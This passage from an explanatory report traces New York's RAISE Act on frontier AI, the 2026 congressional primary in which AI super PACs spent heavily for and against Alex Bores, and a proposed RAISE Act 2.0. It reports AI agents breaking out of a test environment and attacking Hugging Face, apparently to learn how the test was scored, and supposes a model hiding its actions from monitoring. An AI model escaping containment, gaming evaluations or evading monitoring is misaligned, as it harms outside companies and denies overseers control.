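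The new office will receive these reports from both developers and the public. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This settles a point on which Bores and Mowshowitz had read the passed bill differently. The law now defines "deploying" a model as giving it to outsiders and covers internal use in separate clauses.

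The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this power broad. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office cannot change the threshold of 10^26 operations, but from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends. SB 1047 would have created a board with more say over definitions, but Bores had left such a board out of his bill.

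Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the states know what to do with the information. Neither law explains how officials should analyze a company's incident report or its summary of internal risks.

The fines are a tenth of those in the passed text. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation is 0.6 percent of revenue, and for the largest companies it is negligible. The passed text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop. The enacted text has no such clause, though another New York statute allows the attorney general to seek orders against businesses that break the law repeatedly.

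### Distillation, audits and the ban on release

The enacted text omits the distillation clause, which was the clearest product of Bores's technical knowledge. If a large laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then spends $6 million and 5 × 10^24 operations distilling it into a smaller model with similar abilities, only the larger one now counts as a frontier model. Both would have counted under the text passed in June. "They just let China off the hook," one source told Transformer. That overstates the immediate loss, because the passed text would not have covered DeepSeek's V3 either, and there were probably no distillations above $5 million in mid-2025. But the law no longer has the bill's protection against later models that gain frontier abilities at low cost.

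Bores and Gounardes had already given up the yearly outside audit in June. The enacted text requires a large developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators took part. A company can report that they took no part. These requirements are close to what the companies had promised in Seoul in 2024. The enacted text also made outside checking harder by dropping a requirement, in the text the legislature passed, that developers record their tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them.

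The signed law omits the strictest rule in the passed text, a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company can now release a model after alarming test results if it publishes a summary of them and follows its own plan. If the plan includes a promise to hold back any model that fails a certain test, releasing one anyway breaks the law. That requirement is closer to how Bores had described the ban in public than to the clause he had written. But a company does not have to make such a promise, and it can withdraw one by changing its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

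The employee protections did not return either, although California's law has them. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's general whistleblower law may have made them seem unnecessary. Provisions that survived from the passed text include the 72-hour deadline, the reasonable-belief trigger and the clause limiting the law to models with some connection to New York.

### Rival verdicts

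Bores (2026) called the RAISE Act "the most comprehensive AI transparency and safety law in the country" in his constituent newsletter, *The Bores Brief*. Gounardes told City & State that it was the strongest. The City & State article called the law "watered down" in its headline and described the agreement as essentially a rewrite based on California's law.

"Watered down" is plainly correct when the act is compared with the text the legislature passed. To defend "most comprehensive," Bores can point to advantages over SB 53: a shorter deadline, a dedicated office with rulemaking power, and a larger fine for repeat violations. That description is still generous, because California protects employees who report dangers and New York's act added no such protection. Bores was more modest in a television interview during his congressional campaign, calling the act "just one small piece" of what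 AI policy required, according to CBS News' *Alex Bores discusses his candidacy for Rep. Jerry Nadler's seat*.

Lawyers who advise companies saw more continuity than City & State did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the core transparency requirements remained largely intact. That is partly fair, since large developers still have to publish a safety plan, but it leaves out the ban on release.

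Phillips-Robins and Singer see agreement between two large states as the main achievement. They suggest that a law the industry could accept is less likely to come under attack in Washington. A leaked draft of Trump's December order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment in its statement on the signing. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praised both states in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* but said their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

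The harshest criticism came before the sponsors had negotiated any provisions back into the bill. Transformer's source saw little difference between a veto and signing Hochul's draft, because the companies it covered already had to follow the same rules in California. That argument is weaker now, both because of the later additions and because New York's attorney general can sue if California's chooses not to.

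### What early compromise bought

Bores began trying to settle the industry's objections in August 2024, before they could defeat the bill, and was still making concessions in June 2025. These efforts did not protect the rest of the text from changes that December.

Bores may have won over some of the people he negotiated with. According to Transformer's sources, Tech:NYC indicated during the talks that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Transformer, but its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that matching California would create a national standard, "which is what the country needs". The group may have preferred some of Bores's clauses but valued uniformity more.

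Bores was badly placed to dispute that preference because he had copied California's wording in his own law on employees' inventions. When he made his concessions in the spring, no state had a frontier model law that New York could match. California enacted one in September, while the RAISE Act was still waiting to go to Hochul, which gave her a finished text that large companies already had to follow.

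The concessions probably helped the bill reach the floor in June, and without a bill there would have been nothing to negotiate in December. But because the sponsors had already given up the audits and the employee protections, they could not offer to drop them in exchange for keeping the ban on release. The sponsors obtained their additions after legislative leaders refused the governor's draft and risked a veto.

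## The 2026 congressional race and the fight over Bores's record

While Bores was negotiating with Hochul's office, he was running for Congress. Jerry Nadler, who had held Manhattan seats in the House for more than thirty years, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. In October Bores entered the Democratic primary to succeed him in New York's 12th district, and he raised $1.2 million on the first day. The district covers the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side and Midtown, and it is so Democratic that the winner of the primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to take the seat.

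Nearly twenty people were running, according to West Side Rag, a neighborhood news site. The candidates most voters already knew of were Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and George Conway. Lange's *The Race at the Center of Everything* describes Conway as a lawyer and former Republican who was once married to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign manager. The favorite was Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side. He was Nadler's protégé and had been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

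### The first target

Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million by April 2026, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026).

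On 17 November 2025 the group announced that Bores would be its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reproduces CNBC's report of the announcement. The group's leaders were Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. They said Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, and named the RAISE Act as a clear example. They argued that such bills limited growth, undermined national security and left users open to foreign manipulation, and that the country needed a single national framework instead.

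None of the passages CNBC quoted identified a clause of the bill that would do this damage. The group's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable if all fifty states pass their own, but it is weaker against a single bill that covered very few companies and required them to protect their models from theft.

Bores responded to CNBC by citing his degree, his patents and his years in technology, and said his opponents were "scared of people who understand their business". Common Dreams reported that in the version he posted on X, he called this background the "exact profile" the group wanted to go after. He followed it with a donation link.

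The reply was effective because it moved the argument from the bill to the motives of the people attacking it, though it did not address whether Congress should write the rules. Bores also said the group had chosen him because of his expertise. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* quotes an interview in which he said, "I actually deeply understand the technology," and added that opponents could not dismiss him as someone who didn't.

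The group's other choices offer some support for this. Transformer reported that Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, although Scott Wiener, a lawyer who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, was also running for Congress. Timing is another possible explanation. California had already enacted SB 53 when the group made its announcement, while Hochul still had to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act, so an attack on its sponsor could also influence her.

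By most accounts, the group's aim went beyond one seat. Nancy Scola wrote in Politico Magazine in March 2026 that the plan was to damage Bores so badly that other politicians would shy away from regulating AI. Transformer compared it with the 2024 campaign by Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and many in Washington took his defeat as a warning.

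Later events fit this reading. The Associated Press reported in June that Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE Act but kept attacking Bores after accepting the version that became law (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). The law's text could not have been the group's main complaint by then.

### From the bill to Palantir

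The group's first advertisement against Bores ran in December. The group told CNN that this advertisement and another in Texas were the "opening phase" of its effort. Think Big, the affiliate that ran the advertisement against Bores, spent nearly $120,000 on it and then $326,000 on one about Palantir, City & State reported.

News Ghana paraphrased the Palantir advertisement as accusing Bores of building and selling the technology behind deportations. Later advertisements attacked him for taking donations from Palantir employees and for his support from rival super PACs.

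The change of subject followed a general strategy. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future would copy the crypto industry and advertise on whatever was likely to move voters, including immigration, even if the ads never mentioned AI. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, so an ad criticizing a Democrat for regulating it might have won him votes in Manhattan. Working for a company that helped ICE was a far more damaging charge, and other Democrats faced similar criticism. In the neighboring district, a different super PAC attacked Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, because the city had kept money invested in Palantir while he was in office.

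Bores was also open to the charge because he was among the most outspoken critics of ICE in the race. He supported abolishing the agency and called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. On 20 January, Annie McDonough of City & State contrasted that position with his years at the company, noting that public complaints about the ICE contract began well before he left. A week earlier, Kirsten John Foy, president of the civil rights group Arc of Justice, had said more bluntly that New Yorkers could not oppose ICE while sending to Washington people whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it". Foy did not respond when McDonough asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC in the race.

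Bores repeated the defense he had used since 2022, that he never worked on the ICE contract and left the company because of it. In the weeks that followed, his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging that statements in the advertisement were false, but the group refused to back down.

The reporting supports a milder claim than the advertisement's. Bores helped run Palantir's federal business while ICE was a customer, but nobody has produced evidence that he built the system deportation officers used or sold it to ICE.

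When someone on X asked how much of his first-day fundraising total came from people connected to Palantir, Bores answered that current employees had given $15,200, or just over 1 percent. He said donations from former employees were harder to search for quickly.

Supporters thought it absurd for a group backed in part by Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, to attack anyone for working there. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the group a PAC sponsored by Palantir, but the known link is to Lonsdale, not the company. His involvement suggests that ICE contracts were not what bothered the donors, but it has no bearing on whether the advertisement was accurate.

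Palantir owned the two patents Bores cited against Leading the Future, and it employed him for more than half of his "nearly a decade" in technology. He could not easily use those years as proof that he understood the industry without prompting voters to ask what he had done at the company.

### Counting the money

Super PACs must report spending for or against a candidate to the Federal Election Commission, usually within 48 hours of a large purchase and within 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. Published totals therefore go out of date quickly, especially in June. The earliest figures in the table come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

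| Date of count, 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,208 | Transformer |
| 9 April | More than $2.4 million | Not given | Sludge |
| 6 June | About $5.5 million, by subtraction | $6.5 million | New York Times |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
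| 24 June | More than $8 million | More than $19 million | Transformer |

In the New York Times on 6 June, Benjamin Oreskes put the spending for and against Bores at about $12 million. The later figure of $7.6 million is lower because it counts only one side. The final total was more than $27 million because the two sides spent some $15 million in the last two and a half weeks, most of it for Bores.

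Some totals differ because they count different groups. Two versions of an NPR report appeared on public radio sites. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), written before the vote, put AI-backed spending at more than $15 million, less than the Associated Press had already counted. The later version, on WYSU (2026), put spending by "AI and tech groups" at more than $29 million, and The Information reported nearly $30 million. None of these totals includes the $10 million or more that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. His money brings outside spending on the race to around $40 million.

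The picture of Bores as a lone candidate facing the industry's money was accurate in early March, when the groups attacking him had outspent his supporters by more than three to one. By the end, as the table shows, his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. The Nation published his article *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026) on 16 June, around when spending in his favor passed $10 million. The title refers to the amount Leading the Future had pledged. The group had spent $7.6 million by then and spent a little more than $8 million in total.

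### Who paid for the other side

More than $13 million of the support came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. It includes super PACs, which must name their donors, and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to. The nonprofit gave the super PAC that backed Bores nearly $10 million in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

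Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million in February. The company says that money could not pay for federal election activity, which would include advertisements for Bores. But the donation could still have freed other donors' money for elections by covering the nonprofit's other costs. Carson told the Associated Press that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, enough to cover everything his network spent on Bores. Outsiders cannot check where each dollar came from because the nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

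You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, provided another $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people from the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million. At one stage, its only disclosed donor was an Anthropic employee who gave $50,000. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 to Bores's own campaign.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organizers and backed by tech workers, had fewer ties to the AI companies. It had raised $5 million when it began advertising for Bores five days before the vote (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*). The New York State AFL-CIO also backed him. The Nation (2026) described much of his campaign as conventionally progressive, though AI had brought it national attention.

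Leading the Future used the money supporting Bores as an argument against him. Vlasto said the group had predicted from the start that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions to elect him. Bores's rivals also raised the issue. Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and that this had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Bores replied that the choice was to "regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't", and that one company was not fighting another. Carson called it a fight between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters.

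The timing supports Bores. Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November, and the large sums for him came months later. Larsen said he spent his money as a direct result of the threats. The bill was not Anthropic's own, either. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had criticized it, and the company would have had to follow the law like its competitors.

The criticism still has some force. A member of Congress who wants to regulate AI companies would be regulating Anthropic, and he would know that its staff and a network it funded had helped elect him. Campaign law treats super PAC money as independent because the candidate does not control it, whether or not he is grateful for it.

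Describing the fight as OpenAI against Anthropic is not quite accurate for either side. OpenAI's president gave his own money to Leading the Future, as did investors with stakes in many AI companies. Anthropic gave corporate money but disputes that any of it was spent on the race.

### The result, and what people made of it

Lasher beat Bores 39 percent to 35 percent, with 87 percent of the vote counted when Transformer reported the result. Schlossberg finished a distant third. The Information reported a margin of 5,000 votes. At that margin, about 125,000 people would have voted, and the groups backing Bores would have spent more than $400 for each vote he received.

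In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). When he conceded, Bores called Leading the Future's donors "a handful of oligarchs" who wanted no check on their power.

Leading the Future did not claim credit for the result. Vlasto issued a general statement about a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had worked for the RAISE Act, took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it was not responsible. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that "the backlash from their push elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of a seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

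There is some evidence of a backlash. Bores's odds on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events, rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attack also brought him coverage few state legislators get, including an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in April.

The polls fit Calvin's account less well. In early March, after nearly $2 million of attack advertisements, Leading the Future's poll and one commissioned by Conway's campaign both had Bores at 11 percent, while Public First's had him leading with 20. If he started in single digits, the first two polls suggest he had gained little by then. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while those in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. By then the attacks, the coverage and the millions of dollars in his favor were all reaching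 voters, and the polls alone cannot separate their effects. The March polls were also a poor guide to the result. Leading the Future's had Lasher, the eventual winner, at 6 percent.

Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had lobbied Hochul against the bill, thought neither side had got what it paid for. He told Fortune that Public First had wanted to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future got a winner who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a national moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". Carson had reason to play down a possible loss, but Lasher's record supports what he said.

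The result gives almost no evidence of whether Manhattan Democrats wanted the RAISE Act, because both leading candidates, who together won about three-quarters of the vote, had backed it. AI was also a minor concern for most people. In a national survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Many of Lasher's voters probably chose him because Nadler had endorsed him.

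The winner needed only a plurality, because New York City uses ranked-choice ballots for city offices but not for Congress. Nobody knows whom Schlossberg's and Conway's supporters would have chosen between the top two. If 2,500 voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the two would have tied. The Palantir advertisements, Bloomberg's money or Hochul's endorsement might each have lost Bores that many votes. It is equally possible that he would have finished fourth without the attacks.

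The two networks' results in other races do little to clear this up. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a CNBC report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Public First Action had backed candidates in eleven races and lost only Bores's. Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

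A warning to other politicians could have worked even if Bores had won, since it would mainly deter them from introducing bills. Doug Fiefia had received a different kind of warning earlier in the year, when the White House pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. He won his Republican primary for the Utah Senate on the day Bores lost. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and said he would keep working on the issue.

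## After the primary, July to December 2026

Bores lost the primary on 23 June but stayed in the Assembly, where his second two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, the day before the RAISE Act takes effect. In the meantime he founded a national organization on AI policy, and another of his bills became law. Gounardes returned to ideas that he and Bores had given up in 2025.

The new law restricts companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, for users under 18. Kristen Gonzalez sponsored it in the Senate, and Hochul signed it on 28 October. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, it prohibits chatbots from encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and targets bots that pretend to be human or discourage children from seeking help from trusted adults. It takes effect in June 2027. By Bores's classification of AI bills, it is pessimistic, near-term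 and specific, a category he had called crowded in 2025. It also addresses people AI is already harming, whom critics had accused the RAISE Act of ignoring.

### Who Decides

On 15 September Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to give Democrats a common position on AI before the 2028 elections. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, Gioino reported. Bores plans to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats already trust, help each work out its own position, and settle on what he called "a shared floor of an agenda", rather than write a platform and hand it out. Who Decides will operate in eleven battleground states through organizations already active there.

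The method resembles the one used to build the coalition behind the RAISE Act, but those 55 organizations only had to decide whether to support an existing bill. The members of this coalition must first agree on what they want, and a union worried about jobs may not have the same priorities as a group worried about biological weapons.

Bores told Gioino that most voters have "an answer key in their head" on issues such as Medicare, while with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". That is a reason to start early. Gioino compared the issue with gun control, where majorities have wanted stricter laws for decades and Congress has rarely acted. Bores's favorite figure is the 80 percent of Americans who he says want more AI regulation, but legislators can ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey.

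Thirty million dollars is unlikely to change that. Spread over eleven states, it comes to less than $3 million each, while Bores's supporters spent more than $19 million in one congressional district. Bores said he was not trying to outspend Leading the Future or its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, but wished he had the resources to do so.

The launch came a week after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the dangers of advanced AI. By Bores's count, seven major presidential candidates had been in touch since the primary, and sixteen members of Congress since Coxon's resignation. All were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone. Every Republican state senator who voted on the RAISE Act supported it, as did just over half the Republicans who voted in the Assembly. Republican votes will be harder to get if working with one party makes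 AI safety a Democratic cause.

Unless Who Decides publishes a full list of its donors, Bores's opponents are also likely to ask who funds it. During the primary, they raised similar questions about the money from Anthropic's employees and investors.

### Preparing for 1 January

The state office that will run the RAISE Act is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, with Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General Letitia James beside her. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. His background suits a law that works mainly through documents, but judging whether a developer's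 test for biological risk is any good will also take scientists.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. The state can act against a company that does not register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

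The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, has issued guidance on the details. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that companies must file summaries of the risks from their internal use of models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the first-quarter summary for 2027 is due by 30 April. They must renew their registration statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. Companies that fail to file can be fined up to $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

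The guidance also matters for the 72-hour deadline. Suppose an engineer finds logs at noon on Monday that strongly suggest a model hid its actions from the company's monitoring. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred, the report is due at noon on Thursday, even if an internal investigation doesn't confirm the incident until Friday. The company can send what it knows and amend the report later. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the 24-hour warning to the police in an emergency does not replace the report to the state.

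Binding regulations could go further. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department may want to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, where it has been among the most active regulators for almost a decade. Bores had cited the department's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial firms as a precedent for his bill.

Hochul used the portal's opening to launch a testing center at Binghamton University, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, with $55 million in donations and capital. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from the state's Empire AI partnership, and the center will help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. This restores a little of the outside checking the bill lost when its sponsors cut the yearly audit in June 2025, and the reviewers will not depend on fees from the companies. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points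 out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can test a released model much as a customer could, but it has no access to unreleased models, and in 2025 Bores thought more of the risk was coming from inside the companies.

Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue over violations, created a unit for AI cases on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and was still recruiting lawyers later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, James's office had urged technology workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development through its whistleblower portal. Workers whose employers punish them for reporting must still rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

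### The federal threat

Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a legal challenge under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. A White House official told Spangler in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or a court to do it.

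Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* identifies the order's two constitutional grounds as interstate commerce and free speech. The first rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts inferred from Congress's power to regulate trade between the states. It bars a state from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has not acted. A frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a New York rule affects how it works in San Francisco. New York's answer is that the act covers only models with some connection to the state. California's law has no such limit, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the limit could help New York in court. In practice it excludes very little, but the Supreme Court made these challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld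 a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

Free speech may be the stronger ground, because the act mostly requires publication. Courts usually allow a state to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but are more suspicious of making them state opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they treated categories such as hate speech. A company's account of its security measures looks like plain fact, but its assessment of the risk that its model will contribute to a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, even though the company chooses its own methods and wording.

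Congress could also replace the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that November's elections produced historic majorities that promise federal legislation on AI. Bores has said since 2025 that he would prefer a good federal law, and the enacted text makes some provision for one. Davis Polk notes that DIGIT can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, which would spare companies from reporting twice.

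Until then, companies will have to follow three state laws. Crowell & Moring calls the laws of New York, California and Illinois a de facto national standard, while The Paypers stresses that they differ on reporting deadlines and outside audits. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest rule on each point. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, so most large developers will probably have to hire an outside auditor whatever New York requires.

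### RAISE Act 2.0

In May 2026, before the law took effect, Gounardes introduced a bill to strengthen it. The enacted text lets a company promise very little in its safety plan. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) describes the bill as requiring the state office to set minimum standards for the plans, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That would have restored the standard in the version the legislature passed, with the office supplying the specifics that Hochul had found missing. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee.

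At the end of October he and Jordan Wright, a Manhattan Democrat in the Assembly, introduced a much larger bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and BKReader describe its main provisions. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* also reports that the bill would require a yearly outside audit and a senior officer to certify a company's filings. The table compares the bill with the earlier texts.

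| Subject | Introduced or passed in 2025 | Enacted text | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the full duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | More than $1 billion spent on models over three years |
| Outside audit | Every year, until the sponsors cut it in June | None | Every year, with state-licensed examiners |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Ban on release at an unreasonable risk | No ban | The attorney general could ask a court to halt it |
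| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |
| Reports on automated AI research | None | None | Every quarter, and within 72 hours of a significant increase |
| Limits on computing | None | None | The state office could impose them |

The first four rows bring back ideas from 2025, some in a stronger form. A test based on spending would again cover a company with plenty of investment and no products, which today has only light duties and cannot be fined. The threshold is ten times the old one, but training has become much more expensive since 2025. Fines would also grow the longer a violation lasted. A repeat violation that lasted ten days could cost $30 million, the maximum under the passed text. After thirty days it could cost $90 million, or 18 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million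 a year.

Licensing examiners would address two concerns from 2025. An auditor who could lose a state license has a reason not to become too close to a company, and testers have less reason to keep quiet in public if the law requires the company to give outsiders access. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, so that they can question the companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". Finding them will be difficult because most people with that background work for the companies, and Illinois will need auditors at the same time.

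BKReader's summary mentions neither employee protections nor the distillation clause, so cheap distilled models would probably remain outside the law.

The provisions on automated research are new. AI companies increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If that work speeds up, a company could develop models with dangerous abilities faster than its safety staff can test for them, and outsiders would not know until the company released them. Quarterly reports would give the state some warning, but they would need an agreed measure of how much research is automated, and none exists. If a model wrote 90 percent of a company's code while people chose every experiment, the company could honestly report its research as either mostly automated or mostly not.

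The power to limit computing is the most radical part of the bill. If examiners found that a company was running thousands of copies of a model as researchers while its safety tests were months behind, DIGIT could order it to use fewer chips for that work until the tests caught up. Critics in 2025 called training compute a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but that objection has less force here, because using fewer chips usually slows the work whether or not the model is dangerous. A harder problem is that most large AI data centers are outside New York. The state would be telling companies how to run machines in Texas or Tennessee, which would be an obvious target for a lawsuit over interstate commerce. An order to stop offering a model to New Yorkers would be much easier to defend.

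In September Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", an idea from the California fight that Bores had removed from his bill before introducing it. Spangler reports that Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has included kill switches in recent proposals, and that a bipartisan bill in Congress would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems.

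### The Hugging Face breach

The sponsors argue that recent incidents show the need for stronger oversight. Snyder's main example is the July 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research group that investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Bores had to rely mostly on laboratory results and forecasts in 2025, but the new bill's supporters can point to AI agents that attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

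The RAISE Act was not in force in July, but if it had been, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. It clearly lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of the deaths or injuries that would have made this a reportable incident. The enacted definition, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and Pozza, Scott and White set out, also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A cyberattack without human oversight is the kind of event this covers, but nothing suggests losses near the law's threshold.

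The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer. Its exemption for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. The company could still have argued that the agents left the test environment through a hole they found, without deceiving anyone. A state lawyer could have replied that agents that organize an attack outside the sealed environment are evading their developer's controls by deceptive means. The answer would have depended on the logs, which OpenAI held.

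OpenAI would have had a much weaker case under the text the legislature passed in June 2025, because autonomous behavior or a failed safety control could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. RAISE Act 2.0 would probably cover the breach too, since it would require companies to report significant increases in risk within 72 hours.

The faster deadline would have made little difference in this case. By OpenAI's account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th. A report filed 72 hours later would have reached Albany a week after the public learned of the breach. An examiner who had checked the test environment beforehand might have done more good. The company's main failure was in isolating the test, so the incident is better evidence for the bill's provision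 on examiners than for limits on computing. Snyder also said that the outside investigators had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. A state examiner might have more time and access.

In the meantime, a few states have sued or are considering lawsuits over intrusions by AI agents, mostly under general consumer protection laws, according to Legal 500. But these lawsuits come after the damage and depend on someone finding out who caused it.

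### The governor again

The RAISE Act 2.0 was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of the year, so unless the legislature returns before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January under a new number. Bores's term will be over by then.

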